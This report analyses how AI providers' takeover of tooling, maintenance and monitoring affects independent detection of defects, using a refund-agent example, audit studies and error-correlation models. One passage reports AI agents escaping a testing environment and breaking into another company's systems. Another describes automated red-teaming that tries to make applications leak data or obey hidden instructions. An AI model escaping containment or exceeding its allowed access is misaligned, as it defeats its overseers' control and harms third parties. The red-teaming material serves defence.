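# Vertical integration of AI deployment and the loss of independent error detection

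## How defects come to light and what makes a detector independent

Businesses often buy an AI system from several companies. One develops the model and sells access to it, another writes the software that connects the model to the business's records, and a third may run the system and monitor it for problems. Some AI developers now do all of this themselves. Economists call it vertical integration when one company controls successive stages of supply that separate companies could run.

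Separate suppliers can also notice faults in one another's work. Mechanics find faults in cars they did not build, and security researchers find flaws in software they did not write. When the developer of an AI model takes over the work around it, the model's faults might stay hidden for longer, or the developer might find them sooner because it can now see everything.

In this report, the provider is the company that develops an AI model and sells access to it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own business or product. A defect is a fault that can cause failure or harm, even if it has not yet done so. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did.

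### The detection chain

Suppose an online shoe shop uses an AI agent to handle returns. The agent is allowed to pay a refund only after the shoes have reached the warehouse. After the provider updates the model, the agent sometimes takes a printed return label as proof that the shoes have arrived. About one refund in fifty now goes to a customer who has sent nothing back.

In the first case, an outside firm, the integrator, keeps the logs and runs the harness, which is the software around the model that sets its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Somebody has to *notice* a symptom. Three weeks on, the shop's bookkeeper counts more refunds than returned shoes. Warehouse theft would explain that just as well, and if the manager settles on theft, nobody looks further. If the bookkeeper calls the integrator instead, the integrator has to *trace* the symptom to the product. It reruns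 the logged cases on the older model, if the provider still offers it, and the error disappears. (Had the integrator rewritten its own instructions that same Monday, it might well have blamed itself and stopped looking.) Then it has to *connect* the case with others, which it can do because it serves nine more shops and two of them have the same discrepancy in their accounts. It *reports* the fault to the provider, where a support clerk may or may not pass it to an engineer. Someone has to *disclose* the fault so that shops with other integrators check their books, but a confidentiality clause could prevent that. Finally, someone has to *repair* the fault. An integrator in a hurry will add a line to its own instructions, which fixes the problem for its ten shops but leaves the model unchanged for everybody else.

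When the provider runs everything, its monitoring covers thousands of shops. A jump in refunds across all of them could stand out by Tuesday, but the monitor could miss it if it only checks that each refund has a reason attached. Tracing gets much easier because the provider holds both versions of the model, the harness and the logs, and knows what it changed. Connecting gets easier for the same reason. Reporting now happens between colleagues, and how well it works depends on what their managers want to hear. The provider also controls disclosure. It can send the repair to every shop overnight, and a shop that lost money for three weeks may never learn why. The bookkeeper can still notice that shoes are missing, but the person who answers the phone now works for the company whose model is at fault, and the shop has no logs of its own to show anyone else.

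These six steps from symptom to fix make up the detection chain. A defect can go unfixed if any step fails. If each step succeeds four times in five, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.8⁶, or about one time in four.

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot made a calculation of this kind for workplace safety in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (2013). They divided learning from an incident into 11 steps in four stages and asked Dutch safety professionals how well their organisations carried them out. Of the 303 whose answers they used, 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned its response well, 51% that it put the plan into effect well and 38% that it evaluated the result well. Multiplying the four percentages gives an estimate that the organisations learned about 8% of what they could have. This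 is closer to an illustration than a measurement, because the inputs are opinions and the calculation treats a share of respondents as a chance of success. It is perhaps more informative that 20% named evaluation, the last step, as the worst bottleneck and 19% named the reporting of incidents, the first. Under-reporting is also the first symptom of failure to learn listed in *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists.

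If integration doubles the chance that a defect is noticed but halves the chance that a noticed defect is disclosed, the public is no more likely to learn of it, because the two probabilities multiply. The public may still be safer, since a provider can repair a defect without disclosing it. But an undisclosed repair does not help the shoe shop recover its money or warn another provider whose model makes the same mistake.

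### The four layers, and why a company would want them all

An AI system in use has four layers: the model, the tooling around it (mainly the harness), maintenance and monitoring. Maintenance means installing, updating and correcting the system. Monitoring covers the tests and records that show how it behaves.

Each layer of an AI supply chain can belong to a different firm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who does what in these supply chains, describes intermediaries that sell fine-tuning, deployment or monitoring to customer-facing businesses. It also notes that a provider that bundles developer tools with its model can lock those businesses in. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives OpenAI as an example of one company with several roles, since it is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

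Much of the evidence of defects turns up during maintenance and monitoring. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems change constantly, through adjustments to the model, changes in the surrounding software and shifts in what users do. An audit finding that was correct when it was made can mislead within days or weeks. Whoever maintains and monitors the system can see those changes as they happen.

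Firms usually have reasons for owning several layers that have nothing to do with hiding defects. Contracts between firms cost money to write and enforce, and no contract covers everything. Tooling built for one model is worth much less anywhere else, and the model's provider can take advantage of that when the toolmaker's contract comes up for renewal. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and common ownership removes it. A single owner can also change the model and the harness together, and can stop a careless installer from spoiling a good model's reputation. A provider that sells the whole system also keeps the profit that an integrator would have made.

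Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse part of this with a mathematical model of a provider, an independent deployer and a rival provider that arrives later. Merging the provider with the deployer removes the licence fee between them, so the merged firm puts more effort into adapting the model to its users. But the merger also ties the firm to its own model, even where the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Joint profit and consumers' gains both rise if experience with a model makes later adaptation much cheaper, but both can fall if experience helps only a little.

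That experience also matters for detection. An independent deployer has to evaluate the model's behaviour to build on it, and as Xu and colleagues describe, its staff gradually learn the model's strengths and how it fails. They can therefore detect defects as part of their ordinary work. A deployer that is free to switch can also run the same job on two providers' models and see where the answers differ, which is an easy way to find a fault in one of them. A merged firm still learns how its own model fails, probably in more detail, but it has less occasion to compare that model with another provider's.

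### What independence consists of

Engineers who write software for spacecraft and weapons have long employed separate teams to check it, and have had to define "separate". The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguished technical independence (the checkers took no part in development and use their own tools where they can), managerial independence (they choose what to test, how and when) and financial independence (the developer does not control their budget). NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses the same three categories today. These categories suit checkers who can expect to read the code. An outside checker of an AI service may see only what the provider discloses, so for AI it is more useful to divide independence into four kinds.

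A detector is independent in ownership if the maker neither owns nor directs it, in information if it can get facts the maker did not select, in method if it works differently enough from the maker that the two don't overlook the same defects, and in incentive if it does not lose by reporting what it finds. Strictly defined, an independent detector is a party that can find defects and that the maker does not own, pay, direct or supply with all its information. How much such a party adds depends on how much its method differs from the maker's.

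Many real detectors are independent in one way but not in another. In 2026 autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions fixed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. METR (2026), the evaluation group that published the report, says that it edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that checking the claims in OpenAI's own account was out of scope. METR still thought it very valuable to bring in outsiders so early. OpenAI did not own the investigators, but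 it had a lot of influence over what they could examine. The weaker grades of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe have the same limitation, since auditors at those levels rely more on information from the company.

Bad incentives can just as thoroughly undo the independence that separate ownership provides. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and before about 2009 nobody involved seems to have believed the results.

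Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings. In their experiment with 473 factories, 29% of audits under the existing system falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, had a fifth of the readings checked, and later tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and these factories cut their pollution. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new terms. Because the four changes were tested as a package, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

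Independence of method is the easiest kind to overlook, because two detectors can look separate and still share a method. Developers now routinely use one language model to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors but does not remove the shared blind spot. A monitoring firm with no ownership ties to the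 provider may therefore still miss what the provider misses if it uses the provider's model to read the logs.

In the reverse case, a detector has excellent information but little independence of any other kind. The National Research Council's scale runs from an outside team that reports to a part of the customer's organisation with no role in development, to "embedded" checkers who sit with the developers, share their checklists and answer to the same managers. Embedded checkers give feedback fastest, but they risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". The US Air Force told the council's committee that outside checking had caught errors that everyone else would have missed, and that findings arrived later the further the checkers were from the developers.

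Goyal and colleagues see a similar trade-off in AI between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outsiders with little. In their simulated audits, the value of access depended on the task. More queries and computing power helped more than a deeper view of the model's internals when measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but the deeper view was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

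### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that integration removes detectors. An integrator, a maintenance contractor and a monitoring firm can each act on a suspicion without the provider's permission. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues similarly that any alarmed company in a five-company supply chain can help slow down dangerous AI by making further development harder, whereas under full integration everything depends on a single actor. By the same reasoning, a defect would stay hidden if that one company missed it or was reluctant to report it. Losing a detector matters less the more it overlooked the same defects as the provider.

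The rival hypothesis is that integration replaces many poorly informed detectors with one well-informed one. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot whose model, hosting and guardrails each come from a different organisation. Each organisation sees the part it manages, and typically none sees the whole. *Position is Power* (2025) makes a similar point about the layers of instructions that successive firms give a model. If the system becomes biased, a firm cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's or the combination. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise from the interaction of several suppliers' parts and appear only in use. On this view, the shoe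 shop's integrator was poorly placed to detect faults, and found this one because the old model happened to be still on sale and the integrator had changed nothing else that Monday.

If integration removes detectors, outsiders should have found defects that makers missed or kept quiet about, and such finds should become rare where makers take over the repairs and the records. If integration replaces poor detectors with a good one, outsiders' reports should mostly repeat what the maker already knew or fail to trace the defect to its cause. Makers with good telemetry, the data that a product sends back while in use, should also find defects sooner. Both hypotheses could be true at different links of the chain. In the refund example, the provider could trace the fault faster than any integrator, but it alone would decide whether to tell the shops.

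## How far AI providers now run tooling, maintenance and monitoring

Both hypotheses matter only to the extent that AI providers have taken over the tooling, maintenance and monitoring around the model. In 2026 the largest providers moved into all three, partly by building products and partly by buying companies, though other firms still do much of the work.

### Tooling

A provider that sells only access to its model receives text and sends text back. The company that writes the harness can also log which tool the model called, what the tool returned and whether the job was finished.

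HubSpot, which sells software for keeping customer records, is a toolmaker of this sort. Businesses build agents on its Breeze platform by filling in templates, and the platform automatically picks which OpenAI model to use. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined Breeze as one of 30 prominent agents and concluded that neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes, and that the customer cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour. Integration is supposed to remove these gaps in what each party knows.

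OpenAI supplies the model for ChatGPT Agent, writes the harness and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent browses the web, so OpenAI can also see the setting in which people use it. Staufer and colleagues think this allows OpenAI to coordinate safety measures across everything the product does, from answering a question to buying something. Companies that build chat agents on another company's model cannot do that. Ten of the 30 agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and five more come from Chinese companies that also run their own models.

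The index describes the market on 31 December 2025. By then, Google's Gemini Enterprise and OpenAI's AgentKit let businesses assemble their own agents on a visual canvas. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, which lets large companies build, deploy and manage large numbers of agents inside their existing systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that those systems can include customer records, data warehouses and internal ticketing tools. Early customers included Uber and the insurer State Farm. OpenAI argued at the launch that the way companies built and ran agents was holding them back more than the intelligence of the models.

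Anthropic sells its tooling in two forms, and the choice between them affects how a customer can detect errors. The Agent SDK is a kit for building agents on the machinery of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that a customer using the kit can store session state on its own disk or in outside storage, and can send logs to its existing monitoring software. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic hosts the agents and the customer looks up its sessions on Anthropic's site. Even if the model is the same, a customer of the hosted service has to fetch from Anthropic the evidence it could have held from the start with the kit.

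OpenAI was still buying developer tooling companies in November, when it agreed to acquire Pierre Computer (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*).

### Maintenance

Consultancies and systems integrators have traditionally connected new software to a company's records and kept it running. AI providers now send their own staff, usually called forward deployed engineers, to do this work. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes them as software engineers who alternate between working inside customers' teams and on the core product. Palantir, a data-analysis company, pioneered the role, and until 2016 it had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers.

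On 11 May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and majority-owns. OpenAI (2026) said the initial investment was more than $4 billion, from a partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and integrators led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 deployment engineers and specialists that had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July the new company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, expanding its team to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*.

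A typical engagement begins with a diagnosis of where AI would be most useful. The engineers and the customer's managers choose a few workflows, and the engineers then design, build, test and deploy the systems, connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. So the same people build and test the systems, and they work for a company that OpenAI controls.

The Spanish bank BBVA is the best-documented customer so far. 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the bank's staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer proposed a new design, in which some agents check the output of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, which still leaves about one case in five wrong. BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in telling the story. Still, the case favours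 integration, since the provider's engineer apparently knew how to fix a system that the bank's own team could not get right.

Anthropic's counterpart is Ode, a joint venture with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, describes it as a bet that the next fortune in AI lies in deployment. Ode has $1.5 billion in committed funding and bought two smaller firms, Fractional AI in May and Casper Studios in August, according to Millward (2026), in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that it has about 160 senior engineers and that the three lead partners committed around $300 million each. If ownership is proportional to funding, Anthropic owns about a fifth of Ode, a far smaller share than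 OpenAI has of its own venture. But Ode still depends on Anthropic because its engineers install Claude.

How these firms charge will affect which faults they look for. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that the investors and AI companies behind such ventures are still working out their prices. A maintainer paid by results has a reason to find faults that spoil those results, because it loses money on them, but much less reason to find faults that don't affect the agreed measure. If the shoe shop paid for each return processed, a refund for shoes that never arrived would count as a success.

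Other companies are doing the same. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a further Anthropic venture, with hubs in London and Berlin. Hale (2026) reports in *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* that Anthropic and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have deployed thousands of specialised engineers. According to 赵, OpenAI followed Microsoft in setting up a company of this kind. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) reports that Google is also turning to deployment engineers.

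A provider's engineer at the shoe shop would see what the integrator saw, and could also ask the people who trained the model. OpenAI advertises this connection to its research and product teams as "a major advantage", and expects the venture to carry lessons from one customer to the next. The venture could pass on news of a fault in the same way. But the shop would lose an adviser who could recommend a different company's model and still get paid.

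### Testing and monitoring

Promptfoo began as a spare-time project of Ian Webster, an engineer at the chat service Discord who could not find a good way to test AI applications. The software automates attacks on a customer's application. It sends messages to the application through the chat window or the programming interface, much as a user would, and tries to make it leak data, obey hidden instructions or promise things the business cannot deliver. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and tries a refined version. The software does not need access to the inside of the model, so an outsider can use it too. The Next Web reports that more than 125,000 developers had used the open-source version by July 2025, and Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among them.

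On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying the company. OpenAI (2026) said that automated security testing would be built into Frontier, along with reports to help customers document their tests and meet compliance requirements. It promised to keep developing the open-source project, and The Next Web reports that it also pledged to keep the current licence and continue supporting existing customers.

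Some businesses that would never have installed a testing tool will now get one with their platform, which should reveal more faults. The sale ends Promptfoo's independent ownership, though its method can stay the same. The open licence gives real protection, because anyone can read the existing tests, run them against OpenAI's models and continue the project under another name if OpenAI neglects it. But models keep changing, so somebody has to keep writing new attacks, and OpenAI will now employ Promptfoo's core team. It can decide whether they spend the next month on a weakness of its own models or on a feature for Frontier. If it chooses the feature, coverage could get worse even though nobody has suppressed a test.

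Providers have also started to check the code that their models write. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write software for customers, and both companies now offer scanners for security flaws. Anthropic launched Claude Code Security in February 2026, and OpenAI made Codex Security more widely available on the day of the Promptfoo announcement. Because models from one company tend to share mistakes, a scan by the company whose model wrote the code is probably less useful than one by an unrelated tool. It still has some value, particularly if the scanner runs the program and attacks it instead of only rereading the code.

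Claude Managed Agents also lets the model check its own work. The customer defines success, and the model evaluates its output and tries again until it meets that definition. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* describes this feature as a research preview. In Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, the platform as a whole improved success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. Self-checking can remove errors before the customer sees them, but not errors the model cannot recognise, such as treating a printed label as proof that a parcel has arrived.

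### What customers and researchers can inspect

Customers of hosted agents can see much of what happened in their own sessions. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Tracing* explains that a trace shows the steps in one cycle of the agent's work, including the model's responses, its tool calls and anything it delegated to other agents. The dashboard shows each step's inputs, outputs, duration and status. Tracing is on by default for new sessions, and customers can export the traces.

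Anthropic's equivalent is a session viewer. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, the viewer lists every session in the customer's workspace with its status, cost and creation time, and is open only to users with the Developer or Admin role. Customers can also export turns, model requests and tool uses to their own monitoring software through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation also gives a command for downloading a session's raw events.

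These records would help the shoe shop a lot. The bookkeeper probably doesn't have the Developer role, but a colleague who did could open one of the bad refunds and see that the agent had read a return label and then issued the refund. If the shop had exported a copy, it could show the case to an outside expert even after falling out with the provider. But somebody at the shop has to arrange the export, store the data and know what to look for, and small businesses hire a provider's engineers because they have nobody who can do this.

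Reasoning text is harder to get. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and these could help show whether the agent misread the label or disregarded the warehouse rule. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit.

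Customers also have trouble seeing what has changed. Anthropic's list of sessions shows the model's name, so the shop could notice a switch to a new model, but not a change to the provider's hosted harness or to how the provider runs the model. To detect those changes, the shop would have to rerun old cases, as the integrator did.

An outside researcher can see the shoe shop's records only if the shop shares them. Researchers can open their own accounts, run test sessions and read those traces, which may be enough to show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs in real shops. Neither the researcher nor the shop can search other customers' sessions for the fault. The provider holds those sessions and may be able to search them if its contracts allow.

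Researchers can read the harness code for only seven of the 30 agents. Four of the seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, come from companies that run their own models, while most of the agents from independent software firms are closed. A provider can therefore own the harness and still let outsiders read it.

### What the companies publish

Test results from outsiders could partly make up for what customers and researchers cannot see. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no results of internal safety tests for 25. They could document third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, which all belong to integrated providers. Only four agents have their own system card, a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks, and these also belong to integrated providers. Across eight safety topics, 66% of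 the entries for enterprise agents were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents.

On this evidence, integrated providers tell the public more about the safety of their agents than independent toolmakers do. But the evidence covers only what companies publish, because the researchers used public documents and did not test the agents. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the method nor the results. Other companies may run tests they never mention.

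Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. A fault in one of these can therefore appear in many firms' products at once. That gives many people a chance to notice it, but firms that check their logs with the same model may all miss it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators of openness about how they build, test and distribute their models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The drop overstates the change, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. A summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives those four companies 32, 26, 14 and 14 points. Without them, the average would be about 49.

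There is better evidence that some companies actually became less open. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5, at least partly because of the stricter indicators.

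The subjects that companies avoid matter more for finding defects. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. A provider that hosts agents and maintains them on site learns far more about use and effects than one that only sells access to a model. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies more open on many of these topics. However, they found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, so customers who ask for information may get some.

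### Work that other firms still do

Independent toolmakers still had most of the business market at the end of 2025, at least by number of products. Of the 13 enterprise platforms in the AI Agent Index, 11 came from firms other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine of the index's 30 agents explicitly let customers choose among several providers' models, so those customers can still easily test two models by giving them the same job.

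Consultancies remain involved. OpenAI has alliances with Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, Capgemini and McKinsey to bring Frontier to large companies, and it is putting $150 million into a network of partners, 赵 reports. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) describes an agreement that brings OpenAI-trained engineers into IBM's consulting business. By November OpenAI had hired senior executives from AWS and Google Cloud to expand its partner network (Haranas, 2026, *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*).

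Many of these partners are less independent than they look. Capgemini, McKinsey and Bain & Company have invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, so if one of their consultants traces a customer's losses to OpenAI's model, the finding is bad for a company in which their own firm has a stake. Engineers trained by OpenAI may teach IBM's consultants how to recognise faults. These partners can still catch many faults, since they see the customer's records and have a reputation to protect, but they have more reason than an outsider to settle the matter quietly.

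Businesses can avoid much of this dependence with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its report also found that open models reached production 12 points less often than closed ones, which it attributes to tooling. About a quarter of respondents named maintenance and updates as a difficulty, and 22% named the lack of specialised support. The integrated providers now sell tooling, maintenance and support.

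None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so researchers can study how such a model behaves but cannot find out where a fault came from. Open-weight models do make it easier to trace a fault to an update, because users can keep old versions. If the shoe shop had kept last month's copy, it could have rerun the bad refunds on it even if the developer no longer offered that version.

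## What a second detector adds, in numbers

A shoe shop that replaces its integrator with the provider's engineers loses a second detector. The loss may be large or trivial, depending on how many defects the integrator found and how many of those the provider would have missed. A short formula combines the two numbers.

### The formula

Suppose the provider misses a particular defect with probability *a*, and an outside detector misses it with probability *b*. If the outsider's luck with that defect has nothing to do with the provider's, both miss it with probability *a* × *b*. Some defects are harder to find than others, so *a* and *b* vary from defect to defect. Averaging over all of them gives

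P(both miss) = average *a* × average *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if the provider and the outsider tend to miss the same defects, negative if the outsider does best where the provider does worst, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

Take an invented product with 100 defects, half of them plain and half obscure. The provider finds 95% of the plain ones and 65% of the obscure ones, 80 in all. The outsider finds only 40. On average the provider misses 20% and the outsider 60%, and the product of those two rates is 12%. But the number that escape both also depends on which 40 the outsider finds (fractions of a defect are averages):

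| Outsider | Finds of the plain | Finds of the obscure | Defects that escape both | Share the provider must find alone to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both kinds | 40% | 40% | 12 | 88% |
| Good at plain defects | 75% | 5% | 17.25 | 82.75% |
| Good at obscure defects | 5% | 75% | 6.75 | 93.25% |

The covariance accounts for the differences. The provider misses 5% of plain defects and 35% of obscure ones, each 15 points from its average. An outsider that is good at plain defects misses 25% of them and 95% of obscure ones, each 35 points from its average. Both do worse on obscure defects, so the covariance is positive, at 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.0525, and adds 5.25 defects to the 12. Swapping the outsider's strengths makes the covariance negative and subtracts 5.25 from the 12.

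The outsider that is good at obscure defects finds 13.25 defects that the provider missed, compared with 2.75 for the one that is good at plain defects. A customer who compared only hit rates would not see this difference, because each of the three outsiders finds 40 defects.

If integration removes the outsider, the provider has to find the defects the outsider would have caught. It could almost replace the outsider that is good at plain defects by finding the last few plain ones, which would bring its total to 82.5. Replacing the outsider that is good at obscure defects is much harder, because the provider would have to find every plain defect and also raise its success rate on obscure ones from 65% to 86.5%.

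The formula does not depend on who owns the detector, which is a point in favour of integration. If the provider hired a second internal team as good as its first, only 6.25 defects would escape, fewer than with any of the three outsiders. But this assumes that the two teams' misses are independent. If both teams miss the same defects because the log they read never records whether the shoes arrived, 20 defects still escape, as with one team. An outsider that sees only what the provider sends it has the same problem.

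### Counting the defects that nobody found

Comparing what two detectors found also gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch has marks. For defects, the estimated total is the number found by detector A times the number found by detector B, divided by the number found by both. Subtracting the number of defects found by at least one detector gives the estimated number that both missed.

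The outsider that is equally good at both kinds finds 40 defects, and the provider has also found 32 of them. This suggests that the provider finds 80% of all defects. Since it has found 80, the estimated total is 80 × 40 / 32 = 100. Together the two have found 88, so they can estimate that about 12 remain, but they don't know which.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. When the outsider is good at plain defects, the overlap grows to 37.25 and the estimate falls to about 86. The two detectors have found 82.75 defects between them, so the estimate implies that about three remain, when more than 17 do. When the outsider is good at obscure defects, the estimate is too high, at about 120. That error is safer because it leads people to keep looking.

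With one detector, there is no overlap from which to estimate how many defects remain. A provider that has found 80 defects cannot tell from that number whether 5 remain or 50. So integration can leave undetected the defects that only the outsider would have found, and also remove the means of estimating how many were missed.

The provider has partial substitutes for a second detector. It can plant defects and see how many its monitoring catches, but it will plant only the kinds it has thought of. It can split its staff into two teams and compare what they find, but teams with the same training and tools will probably underestimate the number of defects. If its monitor is a language model, the provider can check the model's answers for contradictions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tests this by asking models about a claim and its opposite, for example that one number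 is larger than another and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one, and the provider can detect this without knowing the right answer.

The check exposed between 5% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the models and on how the researchers interpreted their judgements. It would not help the shoe shop. A monitor that mistakes a printed label for an arrival will report both that the shoes have arrived and that they are not missing. Those answers are consistent, so the check would miss the error.

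### Why separate teams miss the same things

The formula grew out of attempts to make software reliable by writing it several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. Swedish railways used a version of this in the Gothenburg area, where the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently, so that two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million.

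In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a mathematical model of why this hope was likely to fail. Some inputs are harder to program for than others. In a flight control system, for example, landing in turbulent wind is harder than flying level in calm air. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail too, even if the two teams have never met. When both teams work in the same way, the covariance in the formula becomes the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative, so independence is the best possible case. It occurs only if every input is equally hard.

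In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that work differently. What is hard for one team may be easy for the other, so the covariance can be negative and the pair can do better than if their failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently of one another. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

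Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The kinds of fault matter as much as the count. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and these were generally more obscure than the rest. Only one programmer forgot to set a value on one path through a function. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the individual slips and leave the shared misconceptions. If so, a similar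 outsider is also likely to miss the defects that survive a provider's own checks.

The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little work experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reproduced the main result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, this time giving the old specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the screening tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the required smallest circle that contains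 them.

Using different agent systems helped a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least one test, 65% failed exactly the same tests when one agent system had written both, compared with 55% when two different systems had. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which two good programs could outvote. When two programs in a trio shared a mistake, their wrong answer won the vote, and the worst trios failed 419 times.

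The evidence is more encouraging for finding faults in an existing product than for writing programs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the earlier models to fault-finding and tries them on an experiment with railway signalling software. The experimenters put eight faults from real signalling work into each of two programs. Computer science students learned either to check the code by reading it or to test what the program did, and each student then examined both programs. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers.

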